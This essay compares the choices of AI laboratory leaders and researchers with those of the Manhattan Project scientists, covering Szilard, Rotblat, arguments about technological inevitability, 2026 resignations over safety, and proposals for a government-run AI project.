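Disaster and regret could each happen without the other. Nuclear weapons have not ended civilisation, yet a physicist could still regret having worked on them. An AI developer might do everything possible to reduce the danger, see the disaster happen anyway, and have no reason to blame themselves.

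The bomb's history offers less evidence of regret than its reputation suggests. Patel asked Rhodes how many of the scientists he had interviewed regretted their work. Rhodes answered that they had gone so far down the road that they no longer thought in those terms, and that they said little about personal guilt. They did regret how governments had handled it. Most had spent the years since the war trying to reduce or eliminate nuclear weapons, although a few, such as Alvarez, were hawks.

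This testimony is limited because Rhodes interviewed surviving veterans decades later. Szilard had died in 1964, and Oppenheimer, who said in 1947 that physicists had known sin, had died in 1967. The average age at Los Alamos was 27, so many of the veterans still alive had been too junior to decide anything. Still, the scientists in this testimony mostly wished that politicians had listened to them, rather than that they had never begun. For an AI laboratory, that is much more relevant to the terms on which it hands over its technology than to whether it should build it.

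Amodei seems to have regret in mind when he describes his aim. He told Chang that he wanted a situation in which "if this set of people can't do it, it couldn't be done", and that although nobody can guarantee success, perhaps one can guarantee that. Anthropic could meet this standard, and so have a clear conscience, even if everything went wrong.

In *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) objects to this way of talking altogether. He accuses the companies of posing as "merely stoic observers of an unavoidable dystopian future" when ordinary safety standards should apply to them as to anyone else. He suggests that customers ask what they are getting for their money and, if the talk of doom continues, ridicule it. Ridicule would not show whether the danger is real. But Newport is right that the people who train these models are not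 observers, and talk of dread can hide the fact that they may therefore have something to regret.

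## Responsibility: Szilard as the model, and Rotblat as the alternative

In June 2026, Emily Chang asked Dario Amodei in Bloomberg's *Inside Anthropic* whether he saw parallels between himself and Oppenheimer. "The figure I most identified with was Leo Szilard," he answered, describing Szilard as the first person to have the idea of a chain reaction. He called Oppenheimer "a failure case" in some ways. Amodei does not believe that larger-than-life people who put themselves at the centre of everything will get the world through AI. Many powerful actors have an interest in the technology, and he thinks it can end well for everyone only if there are checks and balances everywhere.

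He wants those checks to apply to both governments and companies. He told Chang that he was scared of companies having the technology and of government having it, and he called for compulsory testing and auditing of models before release. He added that someone who knew nothing about him or Anthropic would be right to start out distrustful.

Szilard is still a surprising model for a chief executive to choose. Oppenheimer recruited the staff of a laboratory, directed it and spoke for it, much as Amodei does. Szilard never ran a laboratory. His wartime title was chief physicist at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, the centre of the project's plutonium research, but he had very little authority there. Like Szilard, though, Amodei seems to have seen early what was coming.

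### The case for being inside

People at a frontier laboratory can read Szilard's life as an argument for working there. On this reading, someone will build the technology whatever any one person decides, so the people who saw the danger first should help build it rather than leave the work to people who have not seen it. Working inside teaches them what the technology can do and gets them a hearing that outsiders would not get, so they are obliged to speak up.

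Amodei has not publicly derived this argument from Szilard, but he holds a version of every step. He thinks new companies will fill any gap that existing ones leave. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* he said that the value of being the leading company is being able to pull the rest of the industry along, which he calls a race to the top. Some rivals copy a good practice because they admire it, and others because they would look bad if they didn't. His example of copying out of admiration is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which he says Google DeepMind took up after Anthropic. He also accepts the duty that comes with the position, and told Chang that the industry is responsible for thinking through what could go wrong and helping to fix it.

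The weak point in the argument is the assumption that insiders who get a hearing will have an effect. An insider can understand the danger perfectly, tell the right people about it and still change nothing. Szilard's career is a good case to examine because he did almost everything an insider should do, according to the argument.

### What Szilard achieved

Katja Grace, who studies how people have prepared for disruptive technologies, examined Szilard's record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. People had cited him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and reduced the risk, and Grace wanted to check whether that was true. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her main conclusions, with the warning that nobody had independently vetted them.

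Szilard appears to have been a very good forecaster. He foresaw the chain reaction, a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any then in use, and the part such weapons might play in the war with Germany. His actions were much less successful. Grace found it unclear whether he meant his 1934 patent to keep the idea secret or to draw the military's attention to it, and it did neither. His campaign to stop physicists publishing probably slowed the German project, but that project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The Einstein letter alerted Roosevelt and led to a committee, but the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American work.

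This last finding takes away the best example Szilard's admirers have of an insider who changed history by warning a president. It also weakens the account of his life as a tragedy, in which he starts something terrible and then cannot stop it, because he may not have done very much to start it.

Szilard could not steer the bomb's development. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, a short official biography, describes him as dreading the bomb even as he worked on it. After his experiment in March 1939 helped confirm that fission releases spare neutrons, he had little doubt that the world was headed for grief. When Fermi's reactor, which Szilard had helped build, first ran in December 1942, he shook Fermi's hand and told him that it would go down as a black day in the history of mankind.

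By then Groves had tried to get rid of him. In October 1942 he drafted a letter to the attorney general that called Szilard an "enemy alien" and proposed interning him for the rest of the war. Only a hasty telegram from Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago work, stopped Groves from sending it. Groves had Szilard watched instead. In June 1943 security officials recommended ending the surveillance because they had found nothing, but Groves told them to continue.

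Szilard's advice was not consistent either. In January 1944 he urged Vannevar Bush, who had run the uranium research before the Army took over, to speed up work on the bomb. He reasoned that unless atomic weapons were used in the current war, the public would never grasp how destructive they were and would not accept the sacrifices that peace required. Eighteen months later he was petitioning against their use on Japan. Germany's surrender in between was a respectable reason to change his mind, but a colleague who had followed his 1944 advice would have been working against him by 1945.

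### The Franck Report

Szilard spent the spring of 1945 trying to reach President Roosevelt. He wrote a memorandum on the need for international control, meaning an agreement between states to share oversight of the technology, and got another letter of introduction from Einstein. Roosevelt died before they could meet. The new administration sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who had no interest in his ideas.

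On 11 June seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, finished a secret paper for the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. Their chairman was James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), the scientists disclaimed any authority on national policy but felt obliged to speak because events had made them "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware.

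The Franck Report proposed that the United States first show the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. It argued that a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it would find it very hard to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. Even if abolition was hopeless and an arms race was coming anyway, the United States should delay the race as long as possible, and a surprise attack on Japan would show every rival that the bomb worked.

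Franck and colleagues also predicted that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. Franck's group understood the physics and the politics better than most of the officials above them, but it made no difference. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Franck took the paper to Washington on 12 June to present it to Stimson, and one of Stimson's aides misled him.

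Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Fermi did get a hearing, as scientific advisers to the Interim Committee, which was considering how to use the bomb. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, they concluded that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in the political, social and military problems of atomic power. They knew as much about the bomb as Franck's group did and had far better access, but they recommended the opposite. So people who understand a danger may not argue for restraint, even when they are consulted.

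### The petition

Szilard then tried a petition. The first version, of 3 July, asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. It received 59 signatures in Chicago, according to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), and Szilard rewrote it to win more support. The text he submitted, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the Trinity test. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and to make the decision himself in light of his moral responsibilities. Seventy people signed this softer version, eleven more than the first.

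Wigner and the head of the biology division signed, but twenty of the seventy signers were research assistants or had "junior" in their job titles. A few dozen more people signed other versions, some at Oak Ridge. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* puts the total at 155. Most of the project's workers did not know they were making a bomb, so they could hardly object to it.

Nobody at Los Alamos signed the petition because Teller, who was supposed to circulate it, didn't. He later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists had no business meddling in politics, and that he was ashamed of having listened. The two men became bitter opponents in the 1950s, so Teller's account calls for some caution. If it is accurate, Oppenheimer gave this advice within weeks of telling the government that he saw no alternative to using the bomb.

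The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces what happened to the petition. Groves insisted that it go through official channels, so Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves kept it until August, then sent it to Stimson's office. An assistant there stamped it "Secret" and filed it, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it.

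Truman might have ignored the petition anyway. The Allies had published their terms in the Potsdam Declaration on 26 July, and Japan had not accepted them. Truman could have read the petition and decided that its condition was met, although the signers would have replied that the terms were vague and did not mention the bomb.

The signers suffered for the petition to different degrees. Groves looked for evidence of wrongdoing by Szilard after the war and found none he could use. Szilard lost the chance of a post at the new Argonne National Laboratory, largely because of Groves, and moved into biology. The project's files include two lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, believes officials drew up the lists to retaliate. Few signers kept working in the weapons industry,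 since many could not get security clearance and others no longer wanted to make weapons.

This episode supports what Amodei said about checks and balances better than it supports Szilard as a model. Groves ran the project and controlled the only permitted route from its scientists to the president. Franck's group and Szilard had the knowledge, the sense of duty and even a fairly accurate forecast, but no one independent to take it to.

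### Whether a chief executive can do better

Amodei has far more power than Szilard, who could not have delayed a bomb even briefly. Amodei can decide what Anthropic trains and releases, and he can speak to the press or to a senator without military permission. He told Chang that the company had kept its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws, and that this had hurt the business enormously.

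But this power covers only Anthropic's own models, and by Amodei's account it depends on the company's success. Holding a model back is very hard, he said, "if you're not the leading player". Anthropic must therefore get ahead before it can hold models back, and it gets ahead by building very capable models that its rivals then try to match. It also needs a great deal of outside money, and Chang pointed out to Amodei that its biggest backers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have their own agendas. A chief executive can refuse to release one model, and perhaps several, but it is much less clear that he could stop building new ones for two years and still be in the lead.

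Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that people who take the danger seriously should be trying to stop the technology through an agreement between governments instead of founding companies to build it. In his view, a founder who accepts a sizeable chance of killing everyone already has reason not to proceed.

Amodei disagrees. According to the summary published with his extended interview, he said Anthropic's actions lower the probability of catastrophe more than they raise it. This is the right kind of answer, because it compares the world with Anthropic to the world without it. If the chance of catastrophe were 27 per cent without the company and 25 per cent with it, founding it would have been a good decision, even though 25 per cent is appalling.

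Nobody can measure the benefits or the risks of Anthropic's work. The benefits are the safety practices that rivals have copied and whatever Anthropic's warnings have done to make regulation more likely. But Anthropic also puts extra pressure on those rivals to hurry, and it may itself build the model that goes wrong. Amodei has given examples of the benefits but no estimate of the risks. He is also a poor judge of the overall effect, as any founder of the company would be.

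It may be wrong to compare the world with Anthropic only to the world without it. Soares could grant that Anthropic makes the world slightly safer and still ask what its founders might have achieved by spending the same years and talent campaigning for a halt. The answer depends mostly on whether one thinks a halt was ever possible. Amodei told Chang that he does not believe in shutting the technology down, so he gives that option little weight.

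The industry's short history gives Soares some support. OpenAI began as a non-profit that promised a safer path to superintelligence. Amodei worked there, decided he could not trust its leaders, and left to start Anthropic, which was meant to be more careful. The argument for getting inside has therefore already led people to start two of the leading competitors, and the founders of the second did not think the first had kept its promise. A group that came to distrust Anthropic could use the same argument to start a third.

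### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat began with the same fear as Szilard but made a different choice. He had come from Poland to Liverpool in 1939 to work with Chadwick. In a passage quoted by The Independent, he later wrote that when he first realised a bomb might be possible, he tried to put it out of his mind, "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease". In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he said he worked on the bomb only because he feared that Germany would get one.

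Rotblat reached Los Alamos in January 1944 and lodged with the Chadwicks. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, describes a dinner there that March at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany on the Allied side. Bohr, who used to come to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news, talked to him about the arms race he expected after the war.

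Late in 1944 it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their project, and Rotblat asked to leave. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a thick file that made him out to be a Soviet spy. Rotblat showed that its details were false, but the officer still forbade him to tell anybody why he was going. The official reason for his departure was worry about his wife, who was in Poland and did not survive the Holocaust. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, an obituary for *Science*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

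The reason Rotblat heard most often from those who stayed was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right and meant to discuss the bomb's use after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all of these people a minority with a social conscience, and thought most of their colleagues were content to let someone else decide.

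As far as anyone can tell, Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb. The Trinity test took place less than seven months later. Because he had to keep quiet, his example could not persuade anyone at the time. He spent the rest of his scientific career on medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss disarmament. Szilard was also a founding member. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

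Neither Szilard, who stayed, nor Rotblat, who left, changed what happened to Hiroshima. Rotblat at least stopped helping to build a weapon whose purpose he no longer accepted. He could leave because he had joined for a specific reason that could turn out to be false, and it did. "Someone less careful will build it" is a much more durable reason to work at an AI laboratory, because it stays true as long as one less careful competitor exists. An employee who relies on it could stay indefinitely. To be able to leave as Rotblat did, they would have to decide in advance what discovery about the models or their company would make them go.

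Forty years later, Rotblat wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would behave differently if a similar situation arose. He thought people tend to abandon their moral ideas once a war starts, so the most important thing was to prevent such a situation from developing.

### The resignations of 2026

Several people left frontier laboratories in 2026 and publicly gave safety or principle as a reason. None of them mentions the atomic bomb or its history in the statements that reporters have quoted.

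Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February with a letter to colleagues that said "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that he gave no specific reason, though he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. In July more than 1,100 laboratory employees tried to use their position without resigning, by signing a petition to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

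Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives", and called on other staff to rethink their work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that his post had more than 115 million views within a day or so. It also reports that he left two months before his shares would have vested, which makes it difficult to accuse him of promoting the company.

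His former colleagues did not dispute the danger. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic was trying its best. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on supervising advanced models, agreed that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Coxon and Hubinger therefore agree about the danger but differ over what to do about it. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) sets out the usual defence of staying, which is that a company that stops alone hands the lead to others. This defends the company better than it defends any particular employee, because one researcher's resignation does not stop a company.

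According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Few jobs better fit the argument for working inside a lab, since Robinson knew what the company had learned about its models and wrote its public account of it. He evidently concluded that this was not enough, though someone else in the same job might have disagreed.

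On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, asked everybody in that position to leave. His appeal was titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The obvious objection is that the companies would carry on with staff who worry less. Its strength depends on how much the worried staff can change while they are there and how hard they would be to replace. A company could probably replace most of them if they left one at a time, but a large group of scarce specialists leaving together could slow a laboratory down.

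## Inevitability: the bomb would have been built anyway

Bengio's appeal will not move people who believe that AI will arrive no matter who builds it. Some readers of Rhodes conclude the same about the bomb and apply it to AI. Boaz Barak, who later worked at OpenAI, made the fullest case for this view in an August 2023 essay.

*Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* starts from a fact Barak learned from the book: once the discovery of fission was public, physicists in Germany, France, the Soviet Union, Japan, Britain and the United States all saw that a bomb might be possible. "It truly was inevitable," he concluded. That physicists in so many countries saw the possibility is good evidence that no single person could have kept the idea from the world. Even if Szilard had never thought of a chain reaction while crossing Southampton Row, the others would still have read about fission in the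 journals.

But early ideas about how to make a bomb were confused, as Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) explain in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* In May 1939 three physicists in Paris filed a patent for a bomb that would have used hydrogen compounds to slow its neutrons down. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily, but they take so long that the material blows itself apart before much of it has split. A committee in Washington was still writing about slow-neutron bombs in May 1941. Frisch had realised early in 1940 that a bomb needs fast neutrons and almost pure uranium-235, and he and Peierls apparently wrote up the physics in a few days. Physicists in six countries had the general idea, but for about a year very few understood how to make it work. That could easily have delayed the bomb, though it is hard to believe it would have prevented one for good.

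### A cost that falls with time

Barak also offers an explanation of why such things become inevitable. He noticed that most of the Manhattan Project's cost came from hurrying. When its managers had three possible methods, they pursued all three at once, so that the project could survive if two failed. They chose to save time rather than money. In total, the project cost almost 1 per cent of the United States' annual output. After the war, other countries built bombs, or came close to being able to, for much less.

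Barak generalizes from this that the cost of a given advance falls exponentially with time. At first nobody can afford it, then one rich country can with a huge effort, and eventually many can. In his words, the advance goes "from being impossible to being inevitable", and the Manhattan Project took place just as the bomb was becoming possible.

Barak gives a curve without a formula. In the simplest version, an advance that would cost C today halves in cost every h years, so after t years it costs C × 2^(−t/h). Someone willing to spend B can afford it after h × log₂(C/B) years.

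Suppose a technology costs $64 billion today and the cost halves every two years. One government will pay up to $16 billion for it, three others up to $4 billion each, and ten companies up to $1 billion each.

| Years from now | Cost | How many can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $64 billion | Nobody |
| 4 | $16 billion | 1 government |
| 8 | $4 billion | 4 governments |
| 12 | $1 billion | 4 governments and 10 companies |

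If the richest government holds back, nobody else can afford the technology until year 8, when three governments can build it at about the same time. The richest government has then delayed the technology by four years and given up its head start. By year 12, the same fourteen parties can afford it either way.

Barak likewise thinks real pauses are unlikely to make a long-term difference to AI and may create an "overhang", in which several companies or countries reach similar capabilities at about the same time. He suggests that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have come several years later, and probably in more than one country. He does not claim to know whether that would have been better or worse.

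The formula also shows why hurrying costs so much. In the example, each doubling of the budget brings the technology only two years closer, so a government that wants it six years sooner has to spend eight times as much. The Manhattan Project's enormous cost fits this pattern well.

The model's weak point is its assumption that costs fall by themselves. Costs fall because people do research, and the leader often does a large share of it. If the leader's pause in the example also slowed everyone's progress so that the cost halved every four years, the three other governments would wait sixteen years instead of eight. A pause that everyone joined might slow the fall in cost much more.

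The Soviet Union built its bomb quickly partly because the American one already existed, so its speed is poor evidence of how soon it would have built one alone. According to Barak, Stalin had authorised a project in 1942, but the bombing of Hiroshima led him to increase its resources massively. Barak also cites Rhodes's estimate that stolen details, such as the implosion method, probably saved the Soviet Union two years.

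Barak expects AI to follow the same curve as hardware, engineering and algorithms improve, and he is particularly hopeful about training. Training a model with N adjustable settings on a proportionate amount of data takes roughly N² operations with the methods he describes, so a model ten times larger needs about a hundred times as many. Each piece of data adds only a little information, and Barak thinks the work of absorbing it should not grow with the size of the whole model. If he is right, training could require far less computation. But someone has to discover the better method, and many of the people most likely to do so work at the laboratories that a pause would cover.

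He believes that policy can do little about what AI systems will be able to do in the long run, but that it can change how people use them. It was not settled in advance, he writes, that the world would have more than 3,000 thermonuclear missiles ready to launch, that only nine countries would have nuclear weapons, or that none would use one in war after 1945. He thinks that regulation, research funding and the decisions of whoever develops the technology first can all make a profound difference, so someone who agreed with the essay could still spend a career negotiating treaties.

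### "Maybe not so quickly"

Rhodes gave a similar answer when Patel asked him in 2023 whether anyone would have bothered to develop the bomb without the Second World War. He said that the more he looked at the sequence of events, the more he thought it "essentially inevitable, though perhaps not such an accelerated program". Any good physicist could calculate how much energy fission released, he said, and he listed France, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and Japan among the countries that began thinking about a bomb as soon as they heard news of fission.

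The bomb also looked affordable. Rhodes told Patel that Frisch and Peierls expected a plant for separating uranium-235 to cost no more than a battleship, which a country at war could afford. Oak Ridge cost about $1.2 billion, far more than they expected. The bomb looked practical partly because of this mistake, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bomb was inevitable.

Rhodes ended his answer by saying that the bomb would have come, "but maybe not so quickly". That qualification matters as much as the word "inevitable". He explained that the Americans pushed so hard because they thought Germany had already started, and that without the war there would have been no such urgency.

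If the bomb had been delayed by even one year, the war with Japan would almost certainly have ended without it, and atomic bombs would not have killed people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Historians still disagree about how else the war might have ended and how many people would have died. The argument that somebody would have built a bomb eventually doesn't address these questions, because they depend on when it was built.

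Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a much longer delay. Belfield draws mainly on Rhodes's history and on a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner who later opposed nuclear weapons. He thinks the atomic scientists may have brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade. The project took 0.4 per cent of American output in its peak year, a share that would have been harder to justify in peacetime. A bomb in the mid-1950s would have arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953, and Belfield suggests that the prospects for international control might have been much better by then.

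This is speculation, as he acknowledges, and a later bomb could also have been more dangerous. If Barak is right, several countries would have got it at about the same time, and none would have had a monopoly during which it could offer to share control. These worlds are very different, but we can't know which would have been safer.

### The German programme

Belfield's main argument is about why the Americans hurried. He argues that Germany had no serious project to build a bomb, so the Americans were not in a desperate race with it.

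The German army took charge of uranium research soon after the war began in September 1939. In February 1942 it reviewed the results, which by then filled about 140 secret reports. Popp and colleagues show that the review opened and closed with praise for the explosive that might be made from "element 94", which the Americans called plutonium. The technical chapters in between show that nobody had worked on it. They also leave out the splitting of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, which is how a bomb works. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading theorist, had written about half a page on explosives in a 42-page report on reactors, and he described what was really a reactor running out of control.

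The Germans did better with reactors. Around May 1942 Heisenberg and Robert Döpel, in Leipzig, got more neutrons out of an experiment than they put in, perhaps a month or two before Fermi's group did so in Chicago. But their apparatus contained 570 kilograms of uranium and used 140 kilograms of heavy water to slow the neutrons, while Fermi's used some 32 tonnes of graphite. By December Fermi had a working reactor with more than ten times as much graphite, but no German reactor ever sustained a chain reaction.

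In June 1942 Albert Speer, the minister of munitions, became convinced that trying to develop a bomb was pointless, and started the V-2 rocket programme instead. The rockets cost about 2 billion marks. Popp and colleagues estimate that the nuclear work cost 10 million, or half of one per cent as much. They conclude that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means. A few plutonium bombs might just have been possible if an aggressive project had begun by about the middle of 1940, but nobody started one.

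Historians dispute how hard the German scientists tried. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the programme, argues that they did as much as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues sharply disagree, noting that the scientists never worked out how a bomb would function. The dispute hardly matters to Belfield's argument, because both sides accept that the German state never made the industrial effort that a bomb required. Speer decided against that effort three months before Groves took charge of the Army's project, so the Americans spent the whole project racing a country that was not competing.

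The Allies found this out slowly. In Britain, Peierls studied the German physics journals and was reassured to see many leading physicists publishing on other subjects, since they would hardly have had time for that during a crash programme. In March 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to a security officer that a German paper, taken at face value, suggested the Germans were very far behind, but he warned that it might be a deliberate deception. Popp and colleagues accept that no prudent intelligence officer would have treated such clues as proof.

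Houghton (2013) writes in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a dissertation on atomic intelligence, that American officials believed until 1944 that Germany was well ahead. His chapter on this belief is titled "A Reasonable Fear". The decisive evidence came from the Alsos Mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German research. The team captured papers in Strasbourg in November 1944, and its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in any reasonable time.

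By then the false belief had lasted almost two and a half years beyond Speer's decision. Fear of Germany had been needed to get the work going at such speed, but after the belief was corrected, all the scientists at Los Alamos except Rotblat carried on. Popp and colleagues think that by 1944 the project had become so costly and had so much momentum that nobody would have considered stopping it. In a passage quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes how the project's goal gradually shifted "from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon".

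WIRED pointed out in 2023 that an imagined race can drive people as hard as a real one. The scientists at Los Alamos could not have worked much harder even if Heisenberg had been only a month behind them. People at an AI laboratory who feel that a rival is about to overtake them may be right, but their feeling is not evidence of how close the rival is.

### The missile gap, and a mistake in the other direction

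Belfield's second example comes from the late 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and then launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A report to the American government that November warned of a "missile gap". The Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred such missiles by 1961 at the latest, and thousands later in the decade. A surprise attack on that scale could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

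In his first summer at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem. He and another colleague in his late twenties stayed out of the generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. In 1961 a new secret estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, when the United States had about forty. Belfield reckons that the false alarm brought the build-up of these missiles forward by about five years. Again, the Americans did not slow down after learning the truth.

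He adds a case in which the Soviet Union made the mistake. President Richard Nixon had shut down the American biological weapons programme, but in the 1970s the Soviet Union assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons and, at least partly for that reason, built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Readers raised two good objections under the post. One was that Belfield was relying on hindsight, because in 1940 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and a Nazi monopoly would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified a great effort. Belfield largely agrees. He had already written that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", meaning on what they knew at the time, and he replied that the decisions made between 1939 and 1942 were defensible. He thinks better information soon afterwards would have helped the Allies, and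 finds it telling that they did not stop when they got it.

Another reader pointed out that he had chosen two cases that fit his argument and passed quickly over those that didn't. The Soviet bomb is the most awkward of these. According to Houghton, the United States dismantled much of its atomic intelligence service after the war because officials assumed they had years to rebuild it. They put the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb at 1953, which was almost four years too late. Analysts had little information from inside the Soviet Union, so they relied on guesswork and on how long the Americans and Germans had taken. Within five years, American officials had gone from greatly overrating Germany's progress to greatly underrating the Soviet Union's.

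Belfield replied that he had meant to tell a cautionary tale, not to show which mistake is more common. That is fair, but it means that an AI laboratory should not conclude from his account that rivals are always further behind than they seem. He more usefully suggests checking how far along they are by watching where computing power is going, what governments are spending and whether leading researchers have stopped publishing. The last of these worked in the 1940s. Barak notes that physicists in Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan guessed that there was a large American project when their colleagues' names disappeared from the journals.

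### What inevitability can justify

People who call a technology inevitable may mean that it will exist someday, that it will exist by a particular date, or that their own group has to build it. The bomb's history supports some of these claims much more than others.

The history of the bomb strongly supports the claim that a technology will eventually be built, at least when the basic science is public and several capable states want the result. Fission met both conditions from 1939. The bomb is only one case, and the Soviet project borrowed heavily from the American one, but it is very hard to imagine that no country would have pursued the idea for the rest of the century.

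The same history counts against the claim that a technology must arrive by a particular date. Belfield points out that Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all understood during the war that a bomb would take huge resources and probably come too late to affect the result. None of them attempted what the United States did, and the United States did very little between 1939 and 1941. He therefore regards not sprinting to build a bomb as the natural outcome. Producing one by the summer of 1945 required British persuasion, American wealth and a mistaken fear of Germany.

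The claim that a particular group must build the technology has the least support, and inevitability weakens it. If the technology will come anyway, no single group is needed to build it. The group must also show that a rival is close behind and would do worse with the technology. The Manhattan Project's scientists correctly judged how badly Hitler would have used a bomb but overestimated how close he was to having one.

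AI companies can judge their rivals' progress better than the bomb's builders could, because those rivals sell their models and anyone can measure how far apart the leaders are. The commercial race is plainly real, and Anthropic has weakened its release commitments because of competitors. Amodei believes that new companies would fill any gap. That is a reason to expect the technology, but it does not follow that Anthropic should be the one to build it.

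Belfield warns experts against the excuse that they cannot prevent a sprint and may as well join it in the hope of shaping it. He agreed with a reader who concluded that AI laboratories should not justify their work by assuming that others are even closer. He thinks scientists have more power than this reasoning implies, because governments need them to argue for such a project and to carry it out.

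He probably blames the Einstein letter too much, since Washington did little for two years after receiving it. His point about carrying out the work is stronger. One physicist refusing to go to Los Alamos in 1943 would have made no noticeable difference. If most of the physicists had refused, nuclear weapons would probably still have appeared within a decade or so, but there would have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima in August 1945.

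## The state: partnership, takeover or agreement between rivals

The physicists could have refused to work on the atomic bomb, but they needed a government to build it. Only a government could pay for Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the US government also decided where to drop the bombs. People at and around the frontier laboratories draw very different political lessons from this history. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks the state must take charge of a comparable AI project. Dario Amodei wants to supply the state while keeping some limits of his own. A smaller group thinks, as Niels Bohr did about the bomb, that rival governments should agree on controls before the technology is finished.

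### A Manhattan Project for AI

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company regarded this as a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, 165 pages predicting superintelligence by the end of the decade. He wrote in the introduction that the few hundred people who saw this coming might be an odd footnote or go down in history like Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller.

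Those three men agreed about very little. Szilard petitioned against using the bomb on Japan without warning, Oppenheimer advised the government to use it, and Teller wanted a much bigger one. But they all understood early what was possible, and Aschenbrenner admires the same foresight in his friends. In his closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he says he probably knows everyone who could plausibly run the government project he expects, or knows someone who does.

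Aschenbrenner makes the case for that project in *IV. The Project*, beginning with how slowly Washington moved on the atomic bomb. After the Einstein letter, Fermi waited months for $6,000, about $135,000 in today's money, and Szilard thought the authorities had delayed the work by at least a year. Once experiments had convinced most of the scientists, they convinced the government, and the money came all at once. Aschenbrenner saw the same pattern in early 2020, when Congress went within weeks from ignoring Covid to spending more than a tenth of national output on it. He expected Washington to become alarmed about AI in 2026 or 2027, and a government project to be under way by 2028 at the latest. No such project exists yet, though his deadline has not passed.

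His best argument is that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in the world, whoever runs the company that owns it commands something like an army, and democracies settled long ago that elected governments command armies. "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise," he writes. The courts, the constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries. He says the boards that AI laboratories set up to restrain themselves collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days.

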